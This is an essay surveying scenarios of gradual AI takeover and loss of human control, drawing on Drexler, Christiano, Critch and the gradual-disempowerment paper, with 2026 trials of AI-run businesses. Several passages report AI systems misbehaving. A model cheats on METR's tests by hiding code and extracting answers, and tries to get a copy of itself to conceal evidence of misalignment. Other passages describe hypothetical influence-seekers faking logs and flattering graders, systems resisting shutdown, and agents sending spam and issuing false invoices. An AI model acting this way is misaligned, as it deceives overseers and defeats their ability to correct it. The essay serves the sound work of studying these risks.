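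Drexler replies that services can be broad, and that people needn't define the boundaries between them. He points to a Google translation system whose internal "experts" came to specialize during training. But another of his examples supports Ngo's view. Google trained one network to translate 12 language pairs, using no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than for a single pair, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Ngo would predict that combining related jobs sacrifices little performance, though this network still only translated. Drexler treats the overseer's work of selecting and coordinating services as one more bounded task. Ngo expects that reply, and says the disagreement would then be about how well an overseer made of bounded parts could compete.

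The two men do agree on one route to disaster. A company removes its chief executive because she can't improve on an AI's advice and is therefore only an expense. The remaining AI services may then merge into one system with an unbounded goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler considers this more relevant than other threats. That is hard to reconcile with Drexler's confidence that senior people will keep their authority. A founder who controls her company may keep her authority, but shareholders can replace a hired manager.

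### Harm that no service aims at

A network of services could behave badly even if each service behaves well. Gwern's example is navigation apps, which control nothing and only offer each driver a good route. But when many drivers follow the advice, they change the traffic, and driving in the whole area can get worse. The tram services could fail in a similar way. A pricing service cuts late-night fares to fill empty seats, a scheduling service runs more trams for the new passengers, and a maintenance service loses the hours it used for track repairs.

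Drexler expects developers to notice such combinations and avoid them, and he argues that stable parts are easier to correct than an agent that rewrites itself. He also concedes that linked services might develop risky, agent-like behavior, and calls for more study of when this happens. He says competition among services will push the system as a whole toward gaining resources, protecting itself and improving its technology, the goals Bostrom expected of a single agent. Drexler compares this push to the tendencies of an ecosystem or an economy and denies that it is a will. He is probably right that there would be no plot, but people can't switch an economy off, and they can lose out to its tendencies even if nobody intends it.

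### Services in 2026

From the outside, AI products now look much as Drexler described. Companies rent out models as services, and developers train each model before releasing it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though language model technology had moved "far from anything I'd anticipated".

One difference is that much of the general ability Drexler placed in the pool of services now sits inside single models, which can draft a contract, write software and plan a journey. Developers also increasingly run these models as long-lived agents. A coding agent can plan a repair on its own, edit files, run tests and start again when the tests fail, and some products keep notes from one job to the next. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that laboratories make AI more agentic because their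 users want it. Gwern seems to have been right about the demand for agents.

It is less clear that such agents acquire lasting goals. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The lack of known power-seeking gives Drexler's proposal some support, but the agents overreached in pursuit of their assigned tasks. A goal with an end date doesn't limit the means an agent uses before that date. Drexler's design relies on restrictions on resources and information to limit those means, and customers who want more work from an agent have a reason to loosen the restrictions.

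Drexler called his model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and companies can still follow the prescriptive part. They can keep the AI systems that make plans separate from those that critique them, buy the critics from a different developer, and start each job with a fresh copy of each system. These measures cost money, so a rival that skips them can charge less.

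## Losing control to systems that pursue what can be measured: Christiano's 2019 story

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society whose AI does more and more work that nobody can check properly, unlike Drexler's services, which deliver results that a client can specify and check. Christiano thought failure was more likely to involve many AI systems, spread through companies, police forces, ministries and armies, than a single malicious one that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, as in the stock picture of AI catastrophe.

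The story assumes that AI is in broad use before anything goes badly wrong, which is less likely if takeoff is faster. It also assumes that nobody has solved what Christiano calls intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. In the comments, though, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### From a useful measure to manipulation

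Part one of the story starts from the idea that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to use this method to get better at helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because the helper can't quickly find out whether the advice was good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it increases people's ability to pursue easily measured goals more than their ability to pursue other goals. People will try to make up the difference with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as profit or reported crime.

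One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement. Suppose a city scores its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. Both numbers are useful at first, since a district with many complaints probably has a problem, and patrols in a dark park make people safer as well as calmer. The city then puts an AI system in charge of patrols, complaints and public information, and trains it to improve the numbers. Once the easy improvements run out, the system finds that lengthening the complaint form and staying silent about failed investigations also improve the numbers. Officials notice these tricks and ban them, and the system finds others that are harder to detect. Christiano expects this to end with a false sense of security, hidden failures, suppressed complaints, and police who coerce and manipulate citizens.

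Human police have already done a milder version of this. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. It initially made cities much safer, but it also led to widespread underreporting. According to figures Clarke relays, reported crime in New York was down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If so, for every 100 crimes before, there were still 60, and police recorded only 20 of them.

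People eventually caught the CompStat manipulation, and for a while they would catch the AI's tricks too. But as the systems become more complex, designing better measures becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then leave that job to trial and error as well, guided by another measurable target, perhaps the number of scandals. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals resist any large attempt at reform.

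People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

### The cost of braking

Christiano expects some states to slow their adoption of AI, and he thinks they would rapidly fall behind the others economically and militarily. The others would also look more prosperous, because their AI systems are good at creating that appearance.

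Clarke describes the same pressure on a single police chief. If she gives up cheap predictive software because it treats some groups unfairly, reported crime in her department will probably rise and her career will suffer.

His closest historical parallel is New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Each tribe gained by trading with the British for guns and metal tools, and the tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the trade also cost the Māori land, which made room for more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and by 1872 they had substantial influence over its future. A tribe that refused to trade would have been at the mercy of its armed neighbors. The comparison fits the competition well, but the British had aims of their own from the start, which the police system in part one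 doesn't need. (Christiano later disagreed with Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, about how much danger competition would pose if every system served its owner faithfully.)

### Selecting for the appearance of good behavior

Part two adds AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because good scores get it deployed and trusted with more. Its scores would look the same as those of a system that simply does what people want.

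Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worries that they may be common because influence, like the resources in Bostrom's argument, helps with many different goals, whereas the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

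Testing might not remove influence-seeking systems. Suppose one candidate system in a hundred seeks influence. In each round of tests, 99% of the influence-seekers pass, because they study the tests. Only 90% of the straightforward systems pass, because they sometimes make innocent mistakes that look bad. After fifty rounds, slightly more than half of the surviving systems are influence-seekers. These figures are invented, and a test that caught influence-seekers more often than it failed straightforward systems would have the opposite effect. But to design such a test, people would have to understand the systems well enough to catch influence-seekers that have studied how to pass.

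Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the testers must be AI systems too, and the same selection pressure applies to them. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes how a system could earn an undeserved reward by flattering the person scoring it, writing code that breaks the tests, or creating false logs to hide its errors. If people catch it and give it a low score, training may teach it either not to cheat or to make sure nobody finds out. Either lesson avoids the low score, and he thinks it is very unclear which one training would produce.

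Drexler hopes to avoid this by dividing the work among bounded services. Christiano agrees that it may help to avoid training a whole system end to end, because people then understand its reasoning better. But he thinks that once influence-seekers exist, a messy world of many interacting systems gives them more opportunities to expand.

### Why the break would come in a crisis

An influence-seeking system will lose its influence if it misbehaves while people can still replace it, so early on it makes itself useful and looks harmless. Once people depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover from many systems failing together, the system has more to gain from controlling what is left after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

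Christiano expects society to pass the point of no return during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when its ability to recover is lowest. The crisis also triggers the AI failures. If a cyberattack shut down a country's largest ports, for example, the AI systems that route food and fuel would face conditions absent from their training, and some would break down. The shortages would push other systems outside their training conditions, and frightened people would make things worse. If the government tried to shut down a misbehaving automated police force, the force would defend itself. The systems don't need a secret agreement to stop cooperating at the same time, because the same change in circumstances gives every influence-seeker a reason to do so.

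Smaller failures would probably come first, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But Christiano notes that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, which might have persuaded them to take stronger precautions. After the full catastrophe, people could not rebuild as they can after an ordinary disaster, because they would share the world with influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove. People could also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order and found that their automated army ignored it.

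### Whether the story ends in military force

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Christiano's wording misleads readers into imagining a catastrophe without robot armies. Vox, for example, had summarized part one as "human irrelevance". Shulman argued that AI systems that pursue bad proxies or seek influence would end up controlling military force, and that people would then lose everything they own and be unable to fight back even if they united.

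Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of part two, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still expected humanity to fail before an army of robots could defeat it united, because there are easier ways to lose than a clean war. Emphasizing the war could make human unity look like a solution when it would only buy time.

He conceded more about timing, saying that although he had called part one a slow-rolling catastrophe, an AI takeover might follow within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last in which people could still act. Shulman doubted that even this period would be stable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything.

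Shulman could, however, imagine a lasting situation in which AI systems take over the United States and China while humans keep control of Japan's AI systems and robot army. Humans could therefore lose control in some countries and keep it in others, provided those others were strong enough to survive.

### Delegating to an abler agent

Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Because the principal can't see everything the agent does, the agent can often keep a little extra, called an agency rent. For example, a plumber might work eight hours and bill for ten. Hanson read Christiano as predicting that these losses would grow until people were worse off than if they had never delegated anything. He said the large economic literature on agency doesn't support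 this. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are typically modest. He doubts, for instance, that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer ministers.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put the objection to Christiano in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). He replied that ordinary agency rents are enough for his story, because they let AI systems accumulate wealth. Suppose people's wealth grows from 100 to 300 while that of AI systems grows from nothing to 700. People are three times as rich but own only 30% of the total, and would probably lose a conflict. Economists can use their models to estimate the size of these rents, but not to predict whether the agent will later spend them on weapons.

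Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two papers. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Judges, nobles and other ministers can punish a young monarch's minister, but eventually nobody might be able to punish an AI system. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to a contract. That seems doubtful in Christiano's story, because a country that stopped using them would fall behind its rivals.

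Hanson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that delegation itself ruins people, but Christiano doesn't make that claim. It is much weaker against the claim that delegation enriches a future opponent. Economics could still count against this second claim, because copied AI systems could compete for each job as Hanson's ems do, and Carlier and Davidson note that this would limit the rents AI systems could extract. However, rents tend to rise when a task becomes harder to monitor, and at the time Carlier and Davidson knew of no research on how large AI systems' rents could be. Some later work applies the same economics to AI without sharing Hanson's optimism. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses it to analyze AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

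### Whether part one is a catastrophe by itself

Part one doesn't involve human extinction. Clarke argues that it counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right only if it leaves humanity permanently stuck in a worse world than it could have had. He lists several things that would make the situation hard to reverse. Competitors who stop using AI lose out, companies lobby against regulation, and people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. People forget how to do the work themselves, perhaps after the medical and law schools have closed. AI systems may also resist correction, because switching them off would lower the numbers they are trying to raise.

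Most of these obstacles would only delay a correction. A society that depends completely on AI can still improve it, just as a country that couldn't give up electricity can rebuild its power stations. But resistance from the AI systems could defeat every later attempt at correction, so part one seems to need something close to part two's influence-seeking before the loss becomes permanent. Clarke thinks the prospects are better if the AI consists of bounded services like Drexler's. A police service that has to minimize complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to start a long campaign to change what citizens value.

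It is also unclear how bad the permanent world would be. Clarke's possibilities range from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people kept correcting the proxies until the proxies captured most of what matters. He thinks Christiano had in mind something in between, a world that is better than today's but where human values are only one influence among many. History gives some support to the optimistic end, since institutions have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution and life has mostly improved. But people chose those proxies and could understand them, and in part one Christiano assumes this will stop being true.

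### Models that game their tests

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the American developer OpenAI. METR usually gives a model software tasks of widely varying length and estimates its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

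GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

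| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from a rival developer. The 270-hour figure is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

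This is good evidence for the first step of part one, because a capable model improved its score in ways its testers didn't want, and the score stopped being informative. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the story. The testers noticed the cheating, the setting was a test rather than a police force, and METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model may also cheat just to finish a task, without seeking any influence afterwards.

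OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. That is closer to part two, though hiding a fault is still not the same as seeking power. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so visible, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies as well. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

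METR might become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Christiano describes the same uncertainty about what a model learns from a low score. METR says an ordinary test before release can't resolve this uncertainty, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

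## Automated companies that no longer need people: Critch's production web

In his story, Christiano mostly blames AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, while Andrew Critch puts more of the blame on competition between the companies that use them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch describes a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. Humanity dies out in this story, although no single company or AI system takes over.

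### How the companies leave people behind

The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms sell "management assistants" built on it, programs that study a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct staff and settle quarrels without them. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

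The most automated companies negotiate faster and can handle more deals at once. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Soon the group can operate without outside input. One of the companies develops an engineering version of the software, which improves the management version. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

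For a while people do well, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they need for audits. Each company roughly maximizes production in its industry. Its actual objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks that developers tuned for business success during the early boom, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

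Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Scott Alexander had imagined a similar end point in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he wrote after reviewing Hanson's book on emulations. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customer is a mother driving her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with a search algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, because each change raises profits. Later an automated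 fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy is still growing, but people's wishes no longer guide it.

In Alexander's simplest case, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could keep trading forever even if no one else wanted either product. He didn't expect the future to look like this, because he thought superintelligence would probably "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it.

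### An outcome that doesn't depend on who acts

Critch tells the production web story in several versions to show that the ending doesn't depend on who does what. He calls the process the story describes a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a company or an AI system. A process is robust if it continues after something disturbs one of the agents, and agent-agnostic if the result stays the same when different agents carry out the steps.

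Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. Whoever is in front picks the route, and the leader may change several times, but the group still arrives. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade only her.

In the version above, companies automate management first and engineering later. Critch then reverses the order, so that companies begin with coding assistants, use them to build negotiation software, and only later automate management. In another version, some banks automate to keep up with their customers, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and those countries' economies boom.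 Stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose influence. In the end, no government can shut the production web down without fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

There is also a fast version, in which automated trading organisations spread within months. They win people over with free houses and food, and by the second year they are covering the planet with factories that build more factories. All the versions end with people running out of what they need to live. (Critch applies the same idea to a "flash war", where automatic retaliation follows a false alarm.)

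Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from some result. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room cools, whatever cooled it. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Suppose ten companies sell cement, and one goes back to having a person approve every contract. It takes two days to answer offers that its rivals answer in a minute, so builders buy elsewhere. The company either drops the approvals or shrinks until its choice hardly matters. If a government closes one of the other nine, the remaining companies take over its customers and carry on.

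Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure and find ways for competitors to cooperate, as well as give individual AI systems better goals. He considers both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary. He also thinks some robust processes are good, and supports the idea of a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

### Would an aligned company act against its shareholders?

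In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano asked which decisions in the story a well-aligned company would make. He thought such a company would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then hand the proceeds to its shareholders or invest them on their behalf. If its AI chief executive saw a catastrophe coming, it would tell the board. If oxygen ran short, machines that could secure electricity for factories could put the same effort into securing oxygen for people. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, likewise thought the story described ordinary misalignment between AI systems and their owners.

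Critch answered with an example of how a board might lose control step by step. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly, and they correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to make a deal, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. All the boards end up with less control than they wanted, even though each AI system has obeyed its board throughout.

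Christiano called the system in this example plainly misaligned because it keeps its board happy for the moment while drifting ever further from what the board really wants. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He expects companies to make AI reliable enough to gain an advantage over competitors, which may be much less reliable than human survival requires. Their disagreement is partly about the word "misaligned", which Critch was willing to apply to such companies.

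They mainly disagree about how much it costs a company to keep serving people while it competes. Christiano thinks the cost is extremely low if researchers can solve the technical problem of aligning one AI system with one user. His example is an investor who saves 95% of her income in an economy where the average is 99%. He says her share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time it is 10,000 times larger. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is closer to a third.) She can spend five times as much of her income as the average investor and still keep most of her influence.

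Critch agrees that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he thinks companies that ignore human values could gain a larger advantage early in a takeoff. If human oversight makes a company grow 20% more slowly than the economy, its share of the economy falls by 84% over the same 10,000-fold growth. Its owners still become nearly 1,600 times richer, so the lost share need not hurt them unless others use their own wealth to wage war on them or take their property. Christiano pointed to these dangers too, and thought it more useful to discuss the treaties that would prevent them.

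Critch also argued that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate better with each other than the societies as a whole do, because production is a simpler goal to bargain over than everything people value. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition should eliminate such companies. Critch never gave an example that answers the question. He replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but ordinary profit-seeking companies would do that too.

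Christiano's argument about extinction is more convincing, because it is hard to see why AI systems that truly served their owners would let those owners suffocate. Critch's boardroom example still describes a believable way for owners to give up oversight, and it requires only that the systems be slightly misaligned at the start. Rohin Shah, summarizing the story for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought it would lose most of its plausibility if people fixed either the alignment failure or the coordination failure, and Critch agreed.

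### Owners, customers, governments and courts

Critch mentions boards but says almost nothing about dividends, although the companies' shareholders could normally demand some of the profits or replace the directors. Alexander argues that people should always be the "stockholders of last resort", since a person must have invested in the first company even if companies own all the later ones. He can imagine people losing control only by accident. If a hundred layers of companies separate an investor from a mine, and each company slightly misreads the aims of the one above it, the mine may do something the investor never wanted. In a toy calculation where each layer preserves 99% of the investor's intention, only 37% survives all hundred.

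That could produce enormous waste. But owners would lose their companies altogether only if the AI systems refused their instructions or the owners kept preferring growth until it was too late. If the systems obey, the more likely result is the one in Hanson's em economy, where people with capital become very rich and everyone else depends on charity or the state.

People could lose their influence as customers more easily. Suppose people and automated companies each buy $100 billion of goods a year from the web. If the companies' purchases double every year while people's stay level, people account for less than 1% of sales after seven years, and a company could ignore them without losing much revenue. They would still matter as owners and voters. Alexander also doubts that anyone would deliberately finance an economy that served nobody, since companies exist to satisfy some human demand,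 however indirectly.

Carl Shulman thought governments would be the main obstacle to Critch's scenario. A few large powers control most of the AI industry, he wrote in the comments, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that their own lives were at stake. There are few enough of these powers to make a deal, and they could accept slower growth because they are already rich. But the version where banks adapt requires every important government to keep relaxing its rules until it can no longer enforce them.

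Shulman's argument depends on honest advice and on leaders acting before the companies can resist. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

Alexander suggests another reason why enforcement might fail. Someone could write a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a small reward to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it couldn't destroy the business without arresting every driver and passenger. Physical industry should be easier for governments to stop until it can defend itself, because something like a steel mill stands in one place and needs a lot of electricity.

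The legal step of the argument is weaker still. Critch says people could hardly prove harm in court, because antitrust policy follows the consumer welfare standard, under which courts judge a company's conduct roughly by whether it leaves consumers worse off. A company that keeps lowering its prices would usually pass. But that standard applies only to competition cases. A farmer whose well runs dry can sue on other grounds, and a state can limit how much water a factory takes. The farmer may still lose if 5,000 companies each drain a little from the same river and she can't show which of them injured her. Legislators could respond with permits and quotas, so the law fails completely only if governments have already lost the power to make and enforce new rules.

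One reader objected that nearly every version of the story assumes companies can and will make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may resist dealing with machines. Either would slow these changes and give governments more time to act.

### Businesses that AI agents run today

Some startups are trying to build automated companies. Y Combinator's profile of Andon Labs, a startup it backs, gives the company's aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. It gave Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants and planned the shifts. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs' AI-run businesses still employ people for physical work.

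After five months just over $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what the lab paid for the AI alone. Rent, which News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) puts at $7,500 a month, comes to another $37,500 over the same period. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It approved every request for time off, as Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. (Entrepreneur puts the loss at $62,000, which may confuse the loss with the money remaining.)

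Luna also lost track of its own attendance policy. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to search its memory for the policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab owns the shop through a subsidiary, employs the staff and monitors Luna's behavior, so it has kept all the powers that Critch's boards give away. The lab has used those powers to step in several times when Luna overlooked labor law, according to etailment.

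Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was pleased that Luna treated the staff kindly, but he also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money. That finding is the closest any of these trials comes to Critch's mechanism. If it holds up, a shop owner with tougher competitors would have a reason to switch to a more ruthless model, even if she disliked how it treated people.

Other trials went worse. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how the startup Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's model a live phone app, a computer and $350, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had grown from 61 users to 66 but earned no new revenue, and the model had $250.50 left. The startup then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as they could. Its report *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) records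 no revenue after 72 hours and a loss of nearly $3,200, most of it the cost of running the models. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. One collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Another billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, though the startup immediately voided the invoices.

The false invoices resemble the proxy failures in Christiano's story because the agent pursued income without providing anything of value. They also suggest that an automated company could harm people long before it was any good at business. But a three-day test with a crude instruction is weak evidence of what a carefully built system could do, and newer models may soon do better.

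The best result so far comes from Skyfall AI. In July, PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported that the startup planned to buy a company and let an AI try to double its revenue. By November, its system was running three businesses that Skyfall had bought. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. These revenue figures don't establish that either business became more profitable, and three businesses are too few to tell good management from luck.

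None of these trials tested trade between automated companies, which the production web depends on. The nearest case is a Helsinki biotechnology venture whose AI agent is coordinating the construction of a laboratory for about $500,000. Inc. Russia reports that the agent buys equipment and deals with building contractors. It also says that entrepreneurs using such agents still have to check their work, correct mistakes and keep setting new tasks, and that automation sometimes gives them more decisions to make. They could save time by checking less, as the directors do in Critch's example, but for now the harm from mistakes would probably outweigh the time saved.

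## Gradual disempowerment through the economy, culture and the state

In Critch's production web, companies stop needing people and then stop serving them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same could happen with governments and culture, and that people's loss of influence in one area would speed up its loss in the others. In their account, this needs neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor AI systems that seek power or deceive anyone. People lose influence because machines become the cheaper or better choice for one role after another. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the argument later in 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

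The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
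5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and laws affect who makes money.
6. If all these systems drift away from people's interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The central idea is what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, the influence that people have without trying. A government that wants a strong economy needs healthy, educated workers, so it builds schools and clinics even if its leaders care little for the people who use them. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could do without its people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But even the regimes that did these things relied on people, which left some people with influence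 and eventually brought down systems that couldn't meet basic needs.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and Kulveit and colleagues estimate that about 60% of GDP pays for labor. A café serves its customers because they have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work instead, people lose those wages. Unless someone redistributes the proceeds, households then buy less and businesses have less reason to make what households want.

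Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do, so people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, which would leave people no other work to move on to. Rising wages wouldn't prove them wrong, because wages in their simple model rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Hanson also predicts that wages will rise and then fall.

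Competition is the main reason companies would replace people with AI, as in Critch's story, but Kulveit and colleagues add others. An employer has to pay payroll taxes and meet minimum-wage and safety rules for a person, but has few equivalent obligations for an AI system. Expectations can also speed up replacement. If students expect that AI will eventually read medical scans, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals short of radiologists will buy the AI sooner.

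Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose households buy 70 of the 100 units that an economy produces. Over twenty years their purchases triple to 210, but total output grows to 10,000, so they account for only about 2% of demand. Nearly everything else goes to computing centers and to goods that AI-run companies order from one another.

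In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. If household incomes triple while AI companies' demand for land and electricity makes food and heating ten times as expensive, people will be cold and hungry, even if entertainment costs almost nothing. Suppliers may also stop making things that only a few human customers still buy.

The first condition doesn't automatically lead to the second. Two percent of an enormous economy could feed everyone comfortably if people keep what they own and can tax or regulate whoever is bidding for the farmland, both of which depend on the state.

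### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work that attributes much of the spread of schooling and voting rights to this need. They contrast such governments with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue, collect little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government that raised most of its money from a few AI companies would be in much the same position, because its revenue would depend on the power supply to their computers and hardly at all on its schools.

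This tendency has exceptions. Norway has a lot of oil and is a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil. That suggests timing matters, and that countries that already have strong institutions might keep them after the tax base changes.

Governments also depend on police and soldiers who can refuse orders. In the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, leaders remove that check on purpose, but gradual disempowerment could remove it without anyone planning to. A government could automate its police to reduce crime, succeed, and then find that it can also predict protests and break them up before they grow. Elections would continue, but ministers would rely on AI to propose and draft laws and to interpret existing ones, and citizens would need their own AI systems to understand the resulting laws.

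*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to regain it. They could lose that influence while keeping formal authority. Voters who let AI write the budget for ten years are not permanently disempowered if they can still elect a government that stops the practice.

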